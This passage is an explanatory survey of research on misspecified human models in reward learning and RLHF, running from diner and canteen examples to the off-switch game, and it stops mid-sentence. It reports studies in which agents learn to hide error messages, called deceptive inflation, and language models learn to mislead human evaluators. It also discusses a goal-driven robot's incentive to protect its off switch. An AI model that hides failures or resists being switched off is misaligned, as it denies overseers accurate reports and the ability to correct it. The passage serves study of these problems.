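The sum runs over all actions. D is zero when the probabilities agree, and it becomes large when the person often does something to which the model assigns almost no probability. A noisily rational person with the diner's tastes would take cake 34% of the time, but the diner takes it 70% of the time, so the divergence is about 0.27. With the weaker habit, the divergence is about 0.001.

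Their first theorem is a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial, where the person can pick any value in a range. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible demonstrator whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every situation and for every reward function. Yet when the system infers this demonstrator's reward function, the squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The observed actions are also the ones this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on an unlikely sample.

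A dimmer switch that runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) illustrates the construction. The system assumes that people who like the dark tend to choose low settings. The real person follows this model almost exactly, except that if she loves the dark, she hugely overvalues a very narrow band of settings at the bright end. When she chooses 1, the system infers that she loves bright light. Each setting inside the band is more likely than any setting outside it, but the band can be so narrow that she rarely lands in it, which keeps the divergence between the model and her behaviour tiny.

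Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the system happened to observe. If the person used the dimmer again, she would almost certainly choose a setting outside the band, and the new data would move the inference towards her true preference. There is no reason to expect people's real biases to coincide with the observed actions.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the error stays under control. If both the person's real policy and the assumed one are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, then

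expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. Strong log-concavity restricts how the probability of an action changes as the person's wants change. If we plot the logarithm of that probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c, so it can have only one peak. For example, if someone already prefers cake, making cake more rewarding must not lead her to switch to salad.

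In the diner example, this bound is useful when the habit is small but not when it is large. Suppose that no one's preference between the two dishes exceeds 0.85 in either direction. With the habit of 0.1, c is about 0.20 and the bound is 0.011, close to the actual squared error of 0.01. With the habit of 1.5, c falls to about 0.08 and the bound rises to about 6.7. The actual squared error is 2.25, and the limit of 0.85 already prevents it from exceeding 2.9, so the bound adds no information.

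Log-concavity can fail in natural examples. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the plot for "up" has two peaks. The condition also becomes weak for people who choose very reliably. In the two-option formula with β = 1, the curve is nearly flat when the reward gap is large, so if gaps of up to 5 are possible, the multiplier 2/c is about 300.

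They also apply the theorem to two particular biases: a mistaken belief about how actions affect the world, and a discount factor that undervalues later rewards. In both cases, the divergence is at most a constant times the size of the bias. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors near 0.98, as in their experiments, the constant is about 75,000. The result guarantees that the error shrinks to zero as the bias does, but the bound is too loose for a designer to use it to show that a particular bias is harmless.

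Neither theorem limits the harm from acting on the inferred reward, because both measure the distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. Systems infer rewards partly to act in new environments, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify even a small disagreement. If a caterer's software infers that a customer prefers pasta to rice by 0.01 when she prefers rice by 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the ranking is backwards. She loses almost nothing at one lunch, but that small loss repeats at every meal if the software uses the ranking to sign a ten-year supply contract.

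### What the experiments tested

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases fit the optimistic theorem's prediction. They built three 8-by-4 grids in which a simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3, stop early at a waypoint worth 1, or get trapped in lava worth nothing. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The system had to infer which of 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 the goal had. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, so they set off for the distant goal too confidently. Others undervalued the future and settled for the waypoint.

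The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The system had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in from 10,000 observations of play. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the thrusters would push them sideways or had not finished learning the game. In both environments, the reward error rose with the divergence but less than proportionally, and no small divergence produced a large error.

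In a test with real people, ten volunteers played a simplified version of Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They then took a near-optimal player as the assumed human model and gradually mixed in more of the imitation. As the assumed model approached the imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

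These results are good evidence against sudden failures in tasks like these, but the tasks made such failures less likely. The system had to infer only one number in the reward function. In the test with real people, the assumed model also improved by moving straight towards the correct one, whereas a psychologist who revises a theory of human error may fix one mistake and introduce another.

### Which errors leave the ranking intact

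*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the human model still let a system with unlimited data draw the right practical conclusions. It judges those conclusions by two standards rather than by the distance between reward functions. The weaker standard requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable and the system has to choose among the rest.

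They applied these standards to three models. The optimality model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model assumes noisy rationality and scores each action by the reward that would follow if the person acted perfectly from then on. The causal-entropy model is a form of Ziebart's maximum-entropy model, in which a weight α sets how much people value randomness. Because this model also counts later randomness, a person may favour an action that keeps more options open even if it isn't the best one.

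| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any error, as long as people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann row shows why the two habits at the lunch counter have such different effects. With the habit of 0.1, the diner still takes salad more often than cake, so the system recommends the right dish. With the habit of 1.5, she takes cake more often, and the guarantee no longer holds. The weaker standard tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which the best action is still the most frequent, but it excludes the systematic mistakes that matter most, in which people usually do the wrong thing.

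For the causal-entropy model, Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive description of the errors that leave the best policies right, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats that conclusion. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. However, the 2022 paper required an exact match, and Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking.

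Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a small error in the human model can badly distort the inferred preferences. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 when the rankings are identical, 1 when they are opposite, and about 0.5 when they are roughly unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for an error in the assumed effects of actions.

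A person can walk straight home or go by way of a café. Two reward functions for her differ only in that the second adds 95 points for entering the café and subtracts 100 points for leaving it one step later. If she discounts each step by 0.95, the later loss is worth 95 points to her when she enters, so the changes cancel and both reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If she discounts by 0.94, the loss is worth only 94 points, and the café route gains a point, which can reverse her choice. Multiplying the added and subtracted amounts by a thousand would make the gain a thousand points, so a tiny error in the discount factor can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

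Errors about the effects of actions work in a similar way. Suppose a person who tries to go right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives her 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives her 2 points for each diagonal move and takes away 1 point for the straight one. Both average 1 point per attempt, so we can't tell from her behaviour on the slippery floor which one she has. On a dry floor, where she always moves straight, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it.

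A human model is continuous if small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous model can guarantee that small errors in the observed policy cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. This is partly because people with very weak preferences behave almost alike even when their preferences are opposite. A diner who barely prefers cake and one who barely prefers salad both choose at close to 50%, so a slight error can make one look like the other. Excluding weak preferences doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards that nearly cancel, like those at the café, can hide a small real preference.

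This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that a small error in the discount factor caused a small error in the reward. The main difference is how many reward functions the system had to consider. In the grid experiments, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the system could not infer a café that gives 95 points on entry and takes away 100 on exit. Skalse and Abate allowed every reward function, and a single bad pair is enough to break their guarantee. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis, and that some guarantees could hold if the reward functions were limited to a set that still included the true one.

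Skalse and Abate also object to the assumptions behind the optimistic theorem. In most real problems, several reward functions fit the data equally well, but Hong and colleagues assume that only one does. They did this to study errors in the human model separately from ambiguity in the data. The café example suggests that the two problems can't be fully separated, because the error distorts the result by affecting which of the equally well-fitting reward functions is chosen.

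A designer can therefore expect small errors in the human model to cause only small errors in the inferred preferences when a few well-chosen parameters describe what people might want. If the reward function can take almost any form, safety depends on the system favouring sensible reward functions over strange ones, and the theorems on either side of the question don't prove that it will.

### Overestimating how reliably people choose

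Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only error that preserves the full ranking. This result assumes unlimited data, but a real system often acts after seeing a few choices. With little data, overestimating β has different consequences from underestimating it.

The earlier diner prefers cake by 0.85 and has β = 1. A kitchen starts undecided between that preference and an equally strong one for salad. It will buy a month's supply of her favourite once it is 90% sure which dish that is. The table shows the consequences of three assumptions about β.

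| Assumed β | Lead that one dish needs before the kitchen buys | Average wait | Chance of buying the wrong dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 lunch | 1 lunch | 30% |
| 1 (correct) | 3 lunches | About 6 lunches | 7% |
| 1/3 | 8 lunches | About 20 lunches | 0.1% |

If the kitchen overestimates β, it treats one lunch as three lunches' worth of evidence. After a single salad, which she takes on 30% of days, it assigns 93% probability to the wrong answer. If it underestimates β, it waits longer than necessary but rarely makes a mistake. Underestimation is the safer error when waiting does little harm and a wrong decision is hard to undo. It would be the worse error if she went hungry in the meantime.

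### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A system also needs to know what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

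The researchers compared mistakes of this kind by simulating people who demonstrated routes to a goal across four grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route from her own list of options, while the robot interpreted her choice using a different list. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so regret is negative when the wrong list happened to help. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

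| Who has the best route on their list | How the robot's list differs from the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | It lacks some of her options | 0.04 |
| Both | It has extra options | −0.04 |
| Both | It lacks some of her options and has extra ones | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | It has extra options | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | It lacks some of her options and has extra ones | 2.059 |

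When the best route was on both lists, mistakes about the other routes made little difference on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two rows must cancel out if the lists come from a symmetric random process, because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot usually ended up with an equally good route despite its mistake. The large average in the last row comes from a few terrible cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

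Those cases arise when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot doesn't know about the ones she rejected. Suppose a diner can choose only between a greasy pie and an even greasier one, and she takes the first. If the robot doesn't know about the second pie but thinks three fresh salads were available, she seems to have chosen the greasiest dish, so it infers that she likes grease. If it had known about the greasier pie, her choice would have been some evidence against her liking grease.

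Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of options, which makes this reversal less likely. A long list can still mislead, because the robot may infer that people rejected options they never thought of. In an example of a realistic bias, they simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because she took "goal" to mean the place where she had to finish. The best route avoided both the goal and the lava. The robot assumed that she had considered this route and rejected it, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

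### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

The paperclip example showed why people may act in order to teach a machine, but the machine can't always tell whether someone is teaching or just doing a task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she chooses actions that reveal it. They ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

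In one example, a robot watches a person walk home to learn whether it may cross the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person uses either one equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain of it, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. If she is actually literal, the second robot's certainty is unjustified, because she would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed.

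Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person. The proof ranks the four pairings of human and robot. A teacher does best with a robot that models her as a teacher, because that model is correct. She does no better with a robot that models her as literal, but she has adapted her actions to that robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal person does no better if the robot models her as a teacher instead, because that model is wrong. The proof assumes that people's teaching improves on their literal behaviour, but not that they teach perfectly.

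They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others cost points, and the robot had to infer which of eight possible sets of rules applied. In the literal condition, people were asked only to score well themselves. In the teaching condition, they also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the robot that modelled people as teachers did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers.

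The literal robot also did better when people were trying to teach, which the theorem does not predict, although this difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal condition, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

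As with β, the more dangerous assumption is that an action carries more information than it does. A robot that expects a person to be teaching it treats an arbitrary choice of path as a message, and a kitchen that overestimates β treats a passing whim as a firm preference.

### How well the remedies work

Estimating β, the model's rationality parameter, from data is the most obvious fix, but it corrects only one kind of error. It can keep a system from becoming overconfident after a few choices if the scale of the rewards is known, as in a task where the experimenter sets the points. It can't correct the inference about a diner who prefers salad but eats cake out of habit, because changing β only rescales her apparent preference for cake without reversing it.

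Another approach is to check whether any available hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. The easiest case is a choice that the system's model rules out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. They also cite work by Andreea Bobu and colleagues on a subtler case, in which the robot's possible reward functions all leave out something the person cares about.

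Suppose a household robot scores its paths only by length and speed, and its owner keeps pushing its arm away from a sleeping dog. If the dog moves around, the pushes sometimes lengthen the path and sometimes shorten it, and no combination of preferences about length and speed explains them. The best-fitting β is then close to zero, and a robot that estimates β for these pushes will learn almost nothing from them. This is better than learning something false, though the robot still doesn't account for the dog. But if the dog always sleeps on the shortest path, a preference for long paths explains the pushes well, so estimating β doesn't reveal that the model is missing something.

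The cake habit escapes detection for the same reason. A noisily rational person who preferred cake by 0.85 would behave exactly like the diner, and adding soup to the menu wouldn't reveal the habit if it boosted cake by the same amount against soup. This is an instance of the general result that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes. Checking the fit catches errors that make people look erratic but misses errors that make them seem to want something else.

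Improving the human model itself can also help. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, inference improved steadily as the assumed model approached the real policy. Milli and Dragan, however, found that a mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted the teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone, but giving the mixture to the robot did not make its inferences more accurate. They also constructed a case in which, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the model that better predicts behaviour leads to less accurate inferences. Researchers should therefore test whether a better predictive model also improves inference, using tasks where they already know what people want.

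The last remedy changes the feedback instead of the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) study training people to state their preferences in the way the learning system assumes. This suits paid annotators, whom a company can instruct and test before it uses their answers. It can't help with records of ordinary behaviour, such as a year of lunch choices, because nobody produced them with a learning system in mind. Instructions alone may also not be enough. Milli and Dragan's participants knew that someone would learn from them and earned money when that person did well, but the literal model still described 30% of them better. Trainers would need to check each person's answers in a task with known rewards, and a good result there might not carry over to questions where only the annotator knows what she wants.

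## What happens when people cannot see everything they are asked to judge?

In an early experiment on training from human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because they believed it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to introduce an error in the human model that is unrelated to how well people choose. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, so their approval was consistent with what they believed they saw. But training treats a rating as a judgement of what happened, so it rewarded the hand for hovering in front of the ball.

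AI systems increasingly do work that raters don't see. A chatbot may read a dozen web pages before it answers, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, but the person rating the result sees only a paragraph or a summary.

### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a system under these conditions. In their setting, the system sees everything, but the rater sees only an observation of each trajectory, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened, which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the log. Her estimate of the reward is an average weighted by these probabilities:

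estimated reward = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

G(s) is the total reward of trajectory s, and B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives that trajectory after seeing observation o. When she compares two logs, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with her reward estimates in place of the true rewards. The developer fits the formula as though the evaluator had seen the trajectories. If each trajectory always produces the same log, the reward model learns her estimates rather than the true rewards, even with unlimited comparisons, and it gives the highest score to the policy that looks best to her.

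In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can go on to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the user and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent uses a command that discards the error message. Successes appear in the log either way. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5. A rater who finds these equally likely estimates the reward at −2. An openly reported failure has a total of −4, so hiding a failure raises the rater's estimate by 2 but lowers the actual reward by 1.

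The table compares the agent's three options in two situations. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees only the driver in the log assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and she assigns a 90% probability to a hidden failure.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True reward, first situation | Rater's estimate, first situation | True reward, second situation | Rater's estimate, second situation |
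|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the agent should try the installation and report any errors, but during training it learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the agent's results by more than she would under the best policy, so the agent looks better to her. In the second situation, the agent should stop, but a rater this suspicious reads the short log as a cover-up. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because an open failure looks better to her than silence. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up true reward so that the rater underestimates its results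 by less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving to his adviser how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if RLHF's favoured policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the rater's highest average estimate, the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults. The rater's average estimate equals the true reward plus her average overestimation minus her average underestimation. The favoured policy has a higher estimate than the best policy but a lower true reward, so she must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. An agent with no representation of the rater can learn to discard error messages because trajectories without them earned higher scores.

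Making raters more suspicious solves only part of the problem. In the first situation, suspicion above 83% would make honest reporting look best. But if the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should stop, and training won't favour stopping at any level of suspicion. It favours attempting the installation with errors hidden when suspicion is below 83%, and with errors visible when it is above. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while an attempt with hidden errors leaves either that log or a visible success, so on average the attempt looks better than stopping.

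If the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly from it, her mistakes about individual trajectories would cancel out and the training would be sound. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a developer who already knew exactly how an agent behaved would have little need for ratings.

### When the raters are people

The rater in these examples is a formula, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators, who judged a language model's answers to questions and the programs it wrote. According to Lang and Forré, people with limited time or competence came to believe that the model performed better than it did. Lack of time and skill, rather than a missing log, kept these evaluators from judging accurately, but the incentive was the same, because a wrong answer that the evaluator believes is right gets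 as much reward as a right one.

To test whether an imperfect training reward caused this, Wen and colleagues retrained the model with a perfect one, which it earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the new reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to mark answers as "unsure".

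Wen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary training reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators when it was wrong. The comparison supports this but does not isolate the cause, because the perfect reward removed both the rating errors and any incentive to explain. The comparison shows more clearly that approval is a poor measure of progress. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen little or no benefit from the training that made the model more accurate.

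### Modelling what the rater believed

If a developer knows that the rater thought the robot hand was holding the ball, the rater's approval becomes good evidence that she values grasping. This suggests adding her beliefs to the human model. Lang and colleagues asked how much a system could infer from unlimited comparisons if it were given her exact beliefs.

A system with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs can rule out every reward function that predicts different ratings from the ones she gave, but it cannot choose between reward functions whose differences average out under those beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her ratings then depend only on the average reward for the two kinds of success, so they fit a reward of 10 for each,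 but also a reward of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off. A system that adopted the second reward function would hide errors, even though it modelled her beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undetermined, and more ratings of the same logs do not reduce it.

In another of their examples, the system can resolve the ambiguity. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log reports only errors, so a quiet success looks the same as not trying. The system can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs that have only one explanation. Suppose that value is 1, the rater's choices imply an estimate of 5.5 for the quiet log, and the system knows she is 90% sure the log means success. The only unknown is then the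 value of a quiet success, x, and solving 5.5 = 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 gives x = 6.

Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater to test this on four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account learned the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because the ratings in that case did not determine the reward. They also construct a case where a reward function that fits the ratings perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does. Modelling beliefs can therefore fail to improve the policy if the system has no safe way to choose among the reward functions that fit the ratings.

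Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the method's assumptions about the rater's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred rewards. The constant of proportionality can be large if the beliefs come close to leaving some rewards undetermined.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody who reads a long log assigns probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, the broader properties a person cares about. For a piece of code, these might be whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it contains syntax errors or security holes. To use their method, a system must know three things:

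- which features matter to the rater;
- how strongly each feature is really present in each trajectory;
- how strongly she believes each feature is present when she sees an observation.

The system then has to infer only how much she values each feature. They assume her rating is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strong she believes the feature is.

Suppose a rater values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She rates a working program 2 because she doesn't notice its security hole. If she missed every hole, her ratings would be the same whether she hated holes or loved them, and a system could infer that it should add them. Now suppose she notices the hole in a second working program and rates that program −3. A system that has a record of which holes she noticed can subtract the first rating from the second to recover the −5. A system that assumes she noticed both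 holes has to fit ratings of 2 and −3 to programs it treats as equally bad, and its best fit is a penalty of only 2.5.

In general, her ratings determine the reward of everything the system might do if adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she has seen can produce every combination that can really occur. She can misjudge some cases, as long as she recognises each important feature somewhere and the system has accurate information about where she did and didn't recognise it. This second requirement is demanding, because the system can't account for a security hole she missed unless it or its developer can find the hole.

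A belief model can be partly wrong and still work. Lang and Forré say that one model covers another if, whatever the rater's values are, it can reproduce both her ratings and the true rewards. For example, a model might list two kinds of security hole where the rater thinks of only one. It covers her way of thinking because adding its two features together gives hers. If the ratings also leave no ambiguity in the model, it leads to the correct rewards even though it describes her thinking inaccurately. But a broader model can leave more undetermined, so the developer may need ratings of more varied examples. The reverse mistake is worse, because if the rater minds only one of the two kinds and the model lumps them together, there may be no setting of the model that fits what she wants.

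Nobody can write down such a list of features for a real person, so Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply them. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, tools that turn a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. If the model's features can be translated into the rater's in a similar way, and the translation matches both her beliefs and the facts, the model covers hers. They present the proposal as preliminary, and their results are theoretical.

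Developers can also reduce the need for a belief model by showing raters more. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings of partial observations with a few expensive ratings of complete ones, and letting raters ask the system what happened. Asking the system works only if it answers truthfully, and ensuring that is an unsolved problem.

### When raters know something that the system does not

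Raters can also have information that the system lacks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is a common example. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores, which can produce a ranking that most of those people would reject.

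Imagine a canteen that asks its customers to compare cake, soup and salad. Sixty percent of the customers rank the dishes in that order. The other 40% avoid sugar and rank soup first, salad second and cake last, but the canteen doesn't record who avoids sugar. Each customer compares every pair and always picks the dish she prefers.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula adjusts the scores until each dish's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If customers compare every pair equally often, a dish with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the dishes by their share of wins. This is the same ranking as a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option one point for every option a voter places below it.

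| Dish | Points from each customer who likes sugar (60%) | Points from each customer who avoids it (40%) | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Soup | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Salad | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The fitted formula ranks soup first, although 60% of customers prefer cake to soup. It predicts that a customer will pick soup over cake 58% of the time, but only 40% did. Cake would have come first if the canteen had left salad out of the survey.

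The canteen ended up with soup as a compromise because of which dishes were in the survey, not because it had decided to seek one. Soup could be defended as fair, since it is nobody's last choice, but the canteen doesn't need a compromise if it can serve people separately. A system with a record of who avoids sugar could give every customer her favourite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. Cake would then have a wide spread, from which the developer could tell that something unrecorded is affecting the ratings. The system can also use the spread to avoid options that might score very badly. The spread doesn't reveal what the hidden context is, so the canteen would learn that customers disagree about cake but not that sugar is the reason.

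### When raters overlook the difference

A pooled ranking can be wrong even if every rater wants the same thing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who see everything but have limited time and effort to examine it. For each pair of options, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A over B is

η + β (r(A) − r(B))

The reward r is the judgement she would reach after weighing all the relevant information. The multiplier β plays the same role as the rationality parameter but varies between pairs, depending on how easily people notice the difference that matters. The default η is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as its format or its place in the order. Xing motivates the formula with the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort. Xing uses the formula as an approximation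 and doesn't claim to derive it fully from that theory.

Under this model, an even split between two replies could mean that they are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed β, an even split always means that the replies are about equally good. The unnoticed flaw may matter more when the stakes are high, for example when one of two fluent answers about a medicine has the decimal point of the dose in the wrong place.

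Xing gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are replies to a question, and the worst one contains a mistake that the middle one warns against. Raters notice the mistake when they see these two together but often miss it when they compare the worst reply with the best. They choose the best reply over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. The better reply wins a majority in every pair, but the middle reply wins 64% of its comparisons overall and the best only 60%, so the reward model ranks the middle reply first. The arithmetic is the same as in the canteen example, although here there is no hidden disagreement among the raters.

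Making up for inattention takes many more ratings. Suppose that two replies differ in reward by 1 and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of choosing the worse one. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 comparisons if attention (β) is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. When attention is low, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of attention.

These figures assume that the developer knows β and that raters have no defaults. If the defaults are unknown and can differ from pair to pair, any reward function fits any set of choices, because the defaults can account for whatever the rewards don't. Even with no defaults, if attention is unknown, every reward function that agrees with the majority in each pair fits the choices. Training a larger reward model on the same ratings doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

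Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the example of the three replies, the first two add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are actually 0.4. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, these mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

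The result is evidence that no single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each model. The result also doesn't show that attention is the cause. Xing notes that the votes combine many people and many questions, which can produce the same pattern. The canteen's votes also have this pattern, so a developer who finds it can't tell from the votes alone whether raters disagree or overlook things.

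Measuring how people reach decisions might help to separate these explanations. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but decision time revealed something. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore suggests that companies record how long raters take and treat evenly split judgements on safety questions as possible signs that raters missed something.

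It is uncertain whether decision times would expose the misplaced decimal point. In the experiment, the difference was always visible on the screen, and people slowed down when it was small. A rater who doesn't know that a reply contains an error may have no reason to slow down.

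## Will a system that is unsure of our preferences still let us correct it?

A wrong human model does less harm if people can stop the system when they see it going wrong. But a system that pursues a goal has a reason to keep people from stopping it, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to protect its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the danger to the standard practice of giving machines a fixed, known objective. He argues that a machine that is uncertain about the true objective would be more deferential.

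### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into a small assistance game. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a digital assistant could move its owner to an earlier flight. It estimates an 80% chance that the change is worth +4 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −6, because she might have a meeting that morning. She knows which is true. If the assistant acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. If it waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good change and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Waiting raises the expected value by 1.2, which is the expected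 loss she prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If lightning instead switched the assistant off half the time, regardless of what the flight was worth, waiting would have an expected value of only 1.0, and the assistant would do better to act at once.

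### Misjudging how reliable the person is

Real people make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the change is good or bad, then

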